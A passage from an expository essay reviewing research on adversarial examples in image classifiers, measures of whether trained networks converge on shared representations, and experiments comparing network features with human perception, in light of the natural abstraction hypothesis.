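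The researchers also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still received the attacker's label, compared with 3.9% of those built by Nakkiran's method, of which 85.7% went back to their original label. The pattern created by ordinary attacks therefore survives these changes, as expected if it were more than a glitch. However, the networks had trained on pictures changed in the same ways, so some of this stability reflects their training.

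The method cannot fully separate the effects of the data from those of the model, because all five networks shared an architecture and a training procedure. A pattern that fools all of them might be a real property of photographs or a weakness that networks of this kind always develop. The researchers expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, with some attacks involving both.

### Concentric spheres

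In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a task in which the correct concept is very simple. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network has to determine which sphere the point is on. After training on a million points, one of their networks made no errors on ten million random samples, yet it had most of the boundary's axes wrong and assigned some points on each sphere to the other.

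To see how this is possible, suppose the classifier computes a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … and answers "inner" when the total is below 1. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the classifier is perfect if every weight aᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. If there are 500 dimensions, and half of the weights are 0.5 and half are 1.1, every weight is outside this range. But a random point on the inner sphere is spread over all 500 dimensions, so its total is close to the average weight of 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The total would have to be more than ten standard deviations from the average to cause an error. A point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along an axis with weight 1.1 gets a total of 1.1, so the classifier puts it on the wrong sphere.

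On this account, adversarial examples occur because a network can classify nearly every input it encounters correctly without having learned the exact boundary between classes, even if the data contain no fragile pattern. This fits the vulnerability of highly accurate networks, but it does not obviously explain why a network trained on relabelled pictures of dogs can recognise real cats.

If the spheres are a good model of photographs, they create a different problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Distance from the centre is a very natural abstraction, since it summarises 500 coordinates in a single number. The network could have represented this distance exactly by making all its weights equal, but it learned 500 unequal weights that give the same answers on typical inputs. Convergence requires learners to share internal structure, and this network made nearly perfect predictions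 without learning the simple concept. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the network learned a rough version of it. That might be enough for a single choice between two spheres, but not for a system that searches for unusual inputs.

### Superposition

Overlap between a network's stored features could also make it vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small toy networks closely followed the number of features per dimension, but it makes no firm claim about how much of the vulnerability of real networks this could explain.

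A network with only two internal dimensions could sort pictures into cats, dogs, ships and trucks. It could store cat and ship as opposite directions along one dimension, and dog and truck as opposite directions along the other. Its score for "cat" would then be the evidence for a cat minus the evidence for a ship, and its score for "dog" would likewise subtract the evidence for a truck. This works well as long as cats and ships rarely appear together.

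Suppose a picture has 0.5 units of evidence for a cat, 0.4 for a dog and none for a ship or truck. The network classifies it as a cat. If an attacker adds 0.15 units of evidence for a ship, the cat score falls to 0.35 and the dog score stays at 0.4, so the network classifies the picture as a dog, although the cat evidence is still the strongest. With four dimensions, each category would have its own, and the attacker could change the classification to dog only by making the dog evidence exceed the cat evidence.

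Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism on artificial tasks of the same kind, where the correct answer is the category with the most evidence. They calculated from a network's weights which change to the input should fool it most easily. A standard attack found changes in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

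They also varied how categories occurred together in the data. When the categories were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the categories came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all of the categories, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

This result matters for premise 3 because researchers often treat the transfer of attacks between two networks as a sign that both have learned the same fragile patterns. In these artificial tasks, attacks transferred because the networks had packed ordinary features into too few dimensions in the same arrangement. Both the data and the model contributed, since correlations in the data determined the arrangement and the lack of dimensions made it exploitable. Transfer alone is therefore weak evidence that networks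 share features that people can't see.

The evidence from photographs is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches, and restricted the last internal layer to a small number of dimensions. They used the final weights to predict how each attack would change the scores of categories other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. The networks with two dimensions were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for those with ten, so the mechanism is clearest in networks that are too inaccurate to be useful.

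Ordinary networks can become crowded without such a restriction, because common training methods push their activity into fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions containing most of the variation in the network's activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that vulnerability requires it.

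Gorton and Lewis also broke the activity of ResNet-18 down into components and counted how many were active. In the last stage, ordinary pictures activated 126 components on average, and pictures altered by a many-step attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks exploit interference by slightly activating many overlapping features, but also if they add many faint predictive patterns, so the result is consistent with both accounts.

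Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. This counts against superposition as the main cause, because a narrow layer has fewer dimensions in which to store the same information and so should be more crowded. A defender can answer that two networks with the same number of neurons may be equally crowded overall, however the neurons are divided among layers. Stevinson and colleagues add that the number of dimensions does not determine which features interfere. These replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to predict a network's vulnerability from its design.

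*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) tries to combine superposition with the theory of non-robust features. In it, Adam Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features to represent robust features and 70 weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried. Ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest settings.

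The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. Elimadi set the attacks at a tenth of the average input, which the strong features dominate. This gave the attacks a total size of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could swamp any weak feature completely. The network also had to reproduce its input, not predict a label, so the weak features were not predictive in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues intended.

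If superposition explains most adversarial examples, the natural abstraction hypothesis is easier to defend, because networks could have learned the same concepts as people and be fragile only because they store those concepts close together. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it shares space with. Non-robustness would then be weak evidence about whether a feature is a human concept. But their experiments on photographs examine only the final categories, such as "cat" and "truck", which people supplied as labels. They report only preliminary results on features in earlier layers, where concepts that people don't use would be more likely to appear.

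### Fragments of visible patterns

On the remaining account, fragile features are predictive patterns in the data, but they are not foreign to people. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of them respond to small pieces of larger patterns that people do recognise. For example, a network might detect the texture of a dog's nose where a person sees the whole dog. The texture is easy to disturb and means little on its own, but it appears in the picture because the dog does. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with dataset artefacts that have nothing to do with the visible object.

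To test this, they combined two of the 2019 methods. They trained classifiers on relabelled pictures so that the classifiers would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on robustified photographs, which should contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If non-robust features were independent artefacts, these photographs would lack them and the classifiers would do no better than guessing.

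On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on the robustified photographs, where guessing gives 10%. Leakage of robust features could account for some of that accuracy. In the stricter version, with permuted targets, the classifier scored 11% to 14%, so the part that leakage can't explain is small. On a collection of nine kinds of animal, the stricter version gave 22% to 24%, where Springer and colleagues put guessing at 11%. But if dogs were as common in that collection as in the Restricted ImageNet of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier could beat 11% just by answering "dog" often.

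The test also assumes that the robustified photographs contain only robust features. The 2026 replication of the robustified training sets found that fragile features reappeared in networks trained on them. The method may be flawed, in which case above-chance scores don't demonstrate entanglement. Or entanglement itself may have caused the result, because one can't draw a dog's nose without also drawing its texture. This kind of experiment can't easily distinguish between the two explanations.

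Entanglement also implies that attacks computed against a slightly robust network should transfer better than attacks computed against an ordinary one. Two ordinary networks may rely on different fragments of the same dog, while a slightly more robust network should respond to the larger pattern that contains both. Springer and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label mostly failed to transfer from an ordinary network, but succeeded much more often when they came from a network trained against changes of about 1/16. Attacks aimed at any wrong label transferred less well when the source network was too robust. Springer and colleagues allowed changes of up to 2 in these tests, four times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues usually used, so the attacks may have altered some robust features too.

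An ordinary network's accuracy on robustified photographs followed a similar pattern. It scored 58.3% on photographs with the features of another ordinary network, 79.9% on those with the features of a network robust to changes of 1/16, and 56.3% on those with the features of a network robust to changes of 1. Springer and colleagues take this as evidence that slightly robust features are more widely shared than fragile ones. An adversarially trained network scored 9.9% on the features of the ordinary network, which is no better than guessing.

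If most fragile features are fragments of visible objects, the second premise of the argument from non-robust features needs rewording, because people may miss the fragment but still notice the object. A network that uses nose textures to find dogs picks out roughly the same category as people do, although it relies on a poor clue. It departs much less from human concepts than a network that uses a pattern with no connection to dogs. Networks could use different fragments and still classify the same things as dogs, which would fit the hypothesis better than if they all used the same invisible pattern.

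However, Springer and colleagues did not isolate any particular fragment that a network had learned. They use the nose and its texture as illustrations, and their scores show only that the two kinds of feature are connected in some way. To go further, a researcher would have to extract a fragile pattern, find out which part of the animal it comes from, and check that it disappears when that part is missing.

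## Measurements of whether trained models converge on the same representations

Tracing a single fragile feature from one network to another is difficult, so many researchers compare whole representations. They feed the same pictures to two trained networks and compute a score for how similar the networks' internal activity is. These scores are direct evidence about convergence, but large networks can score well by chance, and even a high score that isn't due to chance doesn't show which features the networks share.

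### Ways to compare two representations

The most direct method matches each unit in one network with the unit in the other whose activity correlates with it best over many pictures. This works badly when networks spread the same information over their units differently. Suppose one network has a unit for cats and a unit for dogs, while another has a unit for "cat plus dog" and a unit for "cat minus dog". Both networks hold the same information, but if the evidence for cats and the evidence for dogs vary independently and by the same amount, no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other.

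Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by comparing all the units at once. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the formula for the most common version, linear CKA:

CKA(A, B) = ‖cov(A, B)‖² / (‖cov(A, A)‖ · ‖cov(B, B)‖).

Here cov(A, B) is a table of the covariance of each unit in network A with each unit in network B, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a representation doesn't change it, so the two networks in the cat and dog example score 1.

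A third method is called mutual nearest neighbours. For each picture, it lists the k other pictures that a network represents most similarly to it, then measures how much the lists from two networks overlap. It ignores exact distances. Suppose two networks each represent a picture by a single number, and k is 2.

| Picture | Number in A | Number in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
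|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 3 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Car | 8 | 24 | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 1 |
| Truck | 10 | 20 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. The score is this high partly because each picture has only four possible neighbours. Two unrelated models would share one of a picture's two nearest neighbours on average and score 0.5. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for n pictures with k nearest neighbours each.

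When each picture has only one number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is also 0.80 here. If model B had put the car at 204 and the truck at 200, the neighbours would stay the same, but CKA would rise to 0.90. CKA depends heavily on how far apart a model places very different things, while the neighbour score depends only on which things are close together.

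Researchers can also test whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, they take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, join them with a linear layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible at that point.

### The early record

Early comparisons gave mixed results. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues matched units between separately trained networks and found that the networks reliably learned some of the same features but not others. That year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

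In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which says that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form across different models and tasks. They had found detectors for edges and curves in several vision networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. Detecting edges is an efficient way to encode almost any photograph, so finding edge detectors in several networks gives little reason to expect that networks also represent "dog" in similar ways.

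Amil Dravid and colleagues later found single units that respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models, which they called Rosetta neurons. But Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda reported in 2023 that small networks with the same architecture, trained on the same algebra task, learned different representations from among several that solved the task equally well. This is some evidence against the unique version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, although an algebra task is very different from the physical systems Wentworth has in mind.

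A larger comparison covered hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with varied architectures and training tasks. According to its abstract, quoted in the LessWrong post *universal dimensions of visual representation*, the networks represent natural images with a shared set of dimensions despite large surface differences. The post's author considered this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result is good evidence that vision networks converge, but because all of the networks represented natural images, it doesn't show whether the convergence comes from the world or from the photographs.

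### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Photographs and sentences, in their view, are records of the same events in the world, and a model that gets better at more tasks has to capture more about those events. Good image models and good text models should therefore become more alike. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

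This is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, but weaker in that it doesn't require the shared representation to be small or to divide into separate concepts.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks by which of 1,000 photographs of places each network represented as nearest neighbours. Networks that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks were more similar to one another than networks that did badly were. However, many of the 78 had been trained on synthetic images, and those networks were probably among the weaker ones. The stronger networks may therefore resemble one another partly because they learned from similar photographs.

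Their main test compares vision models with language models:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run each picture through a vision model and its caption through a language model.
3. List the ten nearest pictures to each picture in the vision model, and the ten nearest captions to its caption in the language model.
4. Count how many of the ten are the same, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.
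5. Do this for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and keep the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with text, had the highest agreement scores, but they fell after it was trained further to classify ImageNet photographs. The training task therefore still affects the representation, even in a capable model.

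Agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), without accounting for the selection of the best layers, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer options. The first reason would also explain why fragile features might disappear as models improve. Li and colleagues found that these features transfer poorly between learning paradigms, so they would be less useful to a model that has to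 do many tasks. This is still a prediction, because the comparison of vision and language models did not test for fragile features.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A contrastive learner gets pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

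PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))].

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and their similarity is log 5. For unrelated events, the ratio is 1 and the similarity is 0. Suppose each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. The pictures of rain and an umbrella then occur together as often as the corresponding sentences do, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences end up with the same similarities.

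Huh and colleagues give a small example using real data on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and separately measured how language models represent 20 colour words. Both methods arranged the colours in roughly the same way as a standard map of perceived colour differences.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models agree only to the extent that their inputs share information, and found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement. They also acknowledge that convergence is less evident in robotics, and that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better by using shortcuts.

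Some critics reject the philosophical part of the claim while accepting that models are alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the sequence of events in the idealised world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. The idealised argument supplies one candidate, the table of pointwise mutual information, but that table depends on which events the data include and how often.

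### Similarity scores that grow with model size

A more practical problem with similarity scores is that bigger models can get higher scores without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes.

Width, the number of units in a layer, can raise the CKA score of two networks that have nothing in common. With more units, there are more chance correlations, and CKA adds up their squares. If two networks each have d units with independent random activity, their CKA score on n pictures is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 pictures, this is 0.11 for 128 units and 0.80 for 4,096 units. The chance score for nearest neighbours, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the number of units.

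The other cause is depth. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs of layers to compare. A researcher who reports only the best pair will find a higher score than one who does the same with two shallow networks, even if all the similarities are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by randomly shuffling the captions among the pictures and recomputing the score. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that scores for unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. When the raw score is the highest score over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score over all pairs after each shuffle.

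They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the design of Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the overall geometry. The models also did not agree on the exact distances between neighbours. Video models compared with language models showed the same pattern, as long as the video models were large enough.

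Gröger and colleagues' phrase "largely disappears" is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. The correction also weakens the original result less than one might expect. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first, found only a very weak trend, and then chose nearest neighbours for their main test. The corrected scores support that switch, although switching measures after a weak result is normally a reason for suspicion.

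Agreement on neighbours is also the kind of agreement that matters most for the natural abstraction hypothesis. In Wentworth's example of points that fall into six clumps, learners can agree on the clumps without agreeing on how far apart they are. If models form roughly the same categories, we would expect them to share neighbourhoods. Shared neighbourhoods don't prove that models form the same categories, because two models could agree on neighbours along a smooth continuum that has no clumps.

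In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated representations of text from one model's space into another's without any examples of the same text represented in both. This is hard to explain by chance correlations, since the translation has to find the corresponding structure in the two spaces. But both models in each pair learned from human writing, so the method doesn't test whether a learner without human text would develop similar representations.

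Interpretability researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for shared features. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that such methods assume the shared representation is sparse. Finding sparse features inside each model is therefore weak evidence for that assumption, because the method is designed to find them. Testing whether the features found in separate models match is more informative.

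### Whether robust networks are more alike

The most relevant question for the status of non-robust features is whether networks' representations are more similar after adversarial training removes those features. If they are, the robust features are the convergent ones, and defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis have a reason besides human taste to set the non-robust ones aside.

CKA on ordinary photographs can't show whether two networks use the same features, because different features often occur together. Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Nearly every picture with ears also has a tail, so the two networks respond to the same pictures and get a high CKA score despite using different features.

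*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) separates such features with the procedure Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified training set. If a network relies only on tails, changing a picture of a toucan until the network represents it like a cat gives the toucan a cat's tail. A second network that relies on ears will still represent the picture as a toucan, so the two networks' similarity score will be low.

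For nine architectures trained on ImageNet, average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on these inverted images. This counts against the premise that separately trained classifiers learn many of the same invisible features. But the inverted image from an ordinary network still looks like a toucan, and the second network may represent the visible toucan more strongly than a faint cat pattern that it also recognises. The control set of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks can learn much from one another's features, even if they don't already give those features the same importance.

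As adversarial training made a network more robust, the network became more similar to networks of every other architecture, including those that were not robust. Jones and colleagues propose a modified universality hypothesis, in which diverse architectures converge on similar features if training imposes a strong enough constraint, such as robustness.

Several other comparisons point the same way:

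- Vedant Nanda and colleagues developed almost the same measure independently. As they report in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), adversarial training led four architectures to ignore many of the same changes in CIFAR-10 pictures.
- *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds* (2022) found that similarity between architectures increased with the strength of adversarial training, using a version of CKA that is more sensitive to small-scale structure.
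- *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared networks trained with different learning schemes. Their layers became notably more similar after adversarial training. This complements the results of Li and colleagues.

In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) used a joining layer to stitch together networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two robust networks could be stitched without losing accuracy or robustness, provided that the joining layer was also trained adversarially. Stitching a robust network to an ordinary one preserved accuracy on unaltered images, but the combined network was usually no longer robust.

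Balogh and Jelasity found the main exception when they joined the early layers of a robust network to the last few layers of an ordinary one. They explain that late layers have already grouped the pictures by category, which makes them easy to match. Even networks trained on different classification tasks could be joined at late layers. Agreement in these layers is poor evidence of shared concepts, because it may reflect little more than the task of sorting pictures into a fixed number of categories.

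The most thorough retest, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), found less consistent results using four similarity measures and three collections of photographs. On the full ImageNet collection, more robust networks had more similar representations by every measure. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, only a nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant increase in similarity on ordinary pictures. On inverted images, similarity increased with robustness in all three collections.

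Some of the difference may come from poor training. At the highest level of robustness on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the seven architectures ranged from 57% to 86%, and networks that differ so much in quality are unlikely to have nearly identical representations.

Klabunde and colleagues also found that the networks' answers did not converge. Robust networks agreed with one another on the category of ordinary pictures less often than ordinary networks did. Robust networks make more mistakes, which leaves more room to disagree, but the differences in accuracy between them did not require such low agreement. When the researchers replaced each robust network's final layer with a new one trained in a standard way, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks. The representations were therefore similar enough to support similar answers, and the disagreement came from how the original final layers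 used them.

More robust models do not always have more stable representations. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej and Cloninger (2026) tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and found that the same defences could rank in opposite orders on accuracy under attack and on stability of representations.

The evidence that robust features are more widely shared than fragile ones is fairly good, especially the evidence from inverted images, but the reason for the difference is less clear. Adversarial training rules out the same features for every network, and any shared restriction will tend to make networks more alike. If researchers trained every network to ignore colour, the networks would probably agree more, but that would not show that colour isn't a natural abstraction.

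Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones is more informative, because nobody imposed the rule on the ordinary ones. Jones and colleagues found that the two kinds of network have overlapping representations, but that the overlap is asymmetric. Tests by Springer and colleagues suggest the direction, since ordinary networks could use a robust network's features but robust networks could not use an ordinary network's. Ordinary networks thus seem to learn much of what robust networks learn, along with fragile features that vary more from one network to the next. That pattern fits the natural abstraction hypothesis well, but it would also arise if robust features were simply larger and easier for any network to detect.

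### The world, the data or the architecture

Two models may agree because of the structure of the world, but also because of data that people made or selected, or because the models work in similar ways.

Vision and language models may agree because of how people selected the data, and this explanation is hard to rule out. For example, an editor adds a picture of a bridge to a Wikipedia article and writes a caption containing the word "bridge". A vision model groups the picture with pictures of other bridges, and a language model groups the caption with other captions about bridges. The agreement may reflect a real category in the world, but people had already decided that bridges were worth photographing and naming. Some of the vision models in the test learned without labels, which weakens this explanation but does not eliminate it, because people still chose what to photograph and how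 to frame it.

Training on more varied data, from satellite images to protein structures, would make a better test than the narrow data used so far, and a defender of the hypothesis can argue that the models would then converge on less human representations. But people also design satellites and decide which proteins to study, so the combined data would still reflect human instruments and interests. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on photographs that people took and another on images from cameras that record at random places and times. None of the comparisons described here used this design.

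Models may also converge because their architectures are similar. The vision and language models in the main test of Huh and colleagues are all transformers, which process input as a sequence of pieces. The comparisons between robust networks cover a wider range of image classifiers, but all are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Both could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

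The evidence doesn't favour one cause in every case. Architecture alone can't explain why networks with the same architecture learned different representations in the algebra task, or why the increase in similarity from robustness depended on the collection of photographs. Shared data can't be the whole explanation either, because networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs relied on different features unless adversarial training constrained them. The structure of the world probably contributes to the agreement between picture and text models about which items are neighbours, but no one has yet measured how much.

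### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Even perfect agreement among models would not establish human-compatibility, because the networks might all share the same invisible texture.

The scores are also poor at detecting fragile features. Suppose that 90% of the variation in each of two networks comes from one feature that they share, and the other 10% from a fragile feature unrelated to the one in the other network. Linear CKA gives 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99. If the networks shared the fragile feature too, the score would be 1. The difference of 0.01 would be easy to miss, but an attack based on the fragile feature would work on both networks only if they shared it.

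*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from the philosophy of mind. A unit that responds to cats also responds to whatever always accompanies cats in the data, so its activity alone doesn't show whether it represents cats, cat fur, or "cats or anything with this texture". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Similarity measures based on covariance have the same problem, because they record only that two networks respond together. The inverted images of Jones and colleagues partly solve it by separating features that normally occur together, but they compare one network with another. Comparing a network with a person would require the same separation.

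## Comparisons of model features with human perception

Testing whether a model's features are human-compatible requires human participants. Researchers can't record everything that happens in a person's visual system, but they can show the same pictures to people and networks and compare their answers.

How people respond to adversarial images depends on what they are asked. Someone looking at an altered photograph of a cat may call it a cat every time and still find it slightly more dog-like than the original. Studies have found much more evidence that such alterations influence people's choices than that they make people misidentify the object.

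### How adversarial changes affect people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. The short exposure limited feedback between the brain's visual areas, a process the networks lacked. The researchers designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the picture roughly as the human eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, or up to 40 in some trials, which was enough for people to notice.

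Participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. In the trials with the larger alterations, the picture showed neither. It might show an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that networks would label it "dog". For all three pairs of categories (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage), people chose the intended label more than half the time. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

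In other trials, where the correct category was available, people made more errors on the altered pictures than on control pictures, which had the same alteration added upside down. The control was needed because any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise. The upside-down alterations were equally strong but had little adversarial effect, changing the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

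In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that errors rose by about 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match. They also tested 50 people on pictures of cats and dogs, with no time limit. The participants were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. However, an alteration of this size may cover up details that people need, such as the edge of an ear, while the upside-down version used in the controls covers up something less important.

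Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 levels. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one version of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". For some questions, participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, and for others, the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted version would do no better than chance across both kinds of question.

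With alterations of just 2 levels, people's choices followed the attack 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations followed the attack 85.3% of the time. If the alteration decided some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it would decide 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. The effect on people grew with the size of the alteration, but they made few mistakes even at 16 levels when naming the object in a single picture.

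These results weaken the second premise of the argument from non-robust features, that some predictive features are invisible to people. At least some fragile patterns shift people's judgements in the same direction as networks' outputs, though far less strongly. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, they differ partly in how much weight they give the same information. But the researchers designed their alterations to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. The results are therefore weak evidence about patterns that only one network uses.

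In another experiment, 396 people compared alterations made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network, an older design that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They tended to choose the transformer's alterations as more like the target category. Those alterations followed the edges in the original picture more closely, and people's choices were weakly correlated with this difference.

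### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people understand an adversarial image better when told that a machine has given it a surprising label. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants saw an image and guessed the machine's label.

Four experiments used 48 abstract patterns instead of faintly altered photographs like those in the studies above. A network had labelled the patterns as familiar objects; one, a round golden blob, was labelled "bagel". The table shows how many participants agreed with the network's labels more often than chance would predict, and for how many pictures the participants as a group did so.

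| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Pictures above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| The same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images like television static | Match a label to one of the images | 81% | 100% |
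| 100 altered handwritten digits | The other digits | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

In the first experiment, people agreed with the machine 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the other percentages measure how many people beat chance, which makes the results sound stronger than they are. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser would get one match on average, so two matches are enough to beat chance, and about a quarter of guessers would get at least two. The 88% of people in the table who beat chance is well above a quarter, but they could still have missed most of the machine's labels.

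Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and neural networks on how to label adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. An orange-yellow blob, for instance, is more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel. They then ran five experiments that varied factors such as the images, the available labels and the method of attack. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

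Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people truly recognised most of the images. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, where a person notices the resemblance without believing that a dog is there. A network that must choose a label cannot express that distinction. The experiments show that people can find some resemblance between an adversarial image and its label when they know the options, which is much weaker than sharing a concept with the network.

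Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could decipher the faintest alterations, which may change a pixel by less than a screen can display. They argued that a failure to decipher them may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in concepts. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a creature with human concepts and sharper eyes might use the same patterns as the network.

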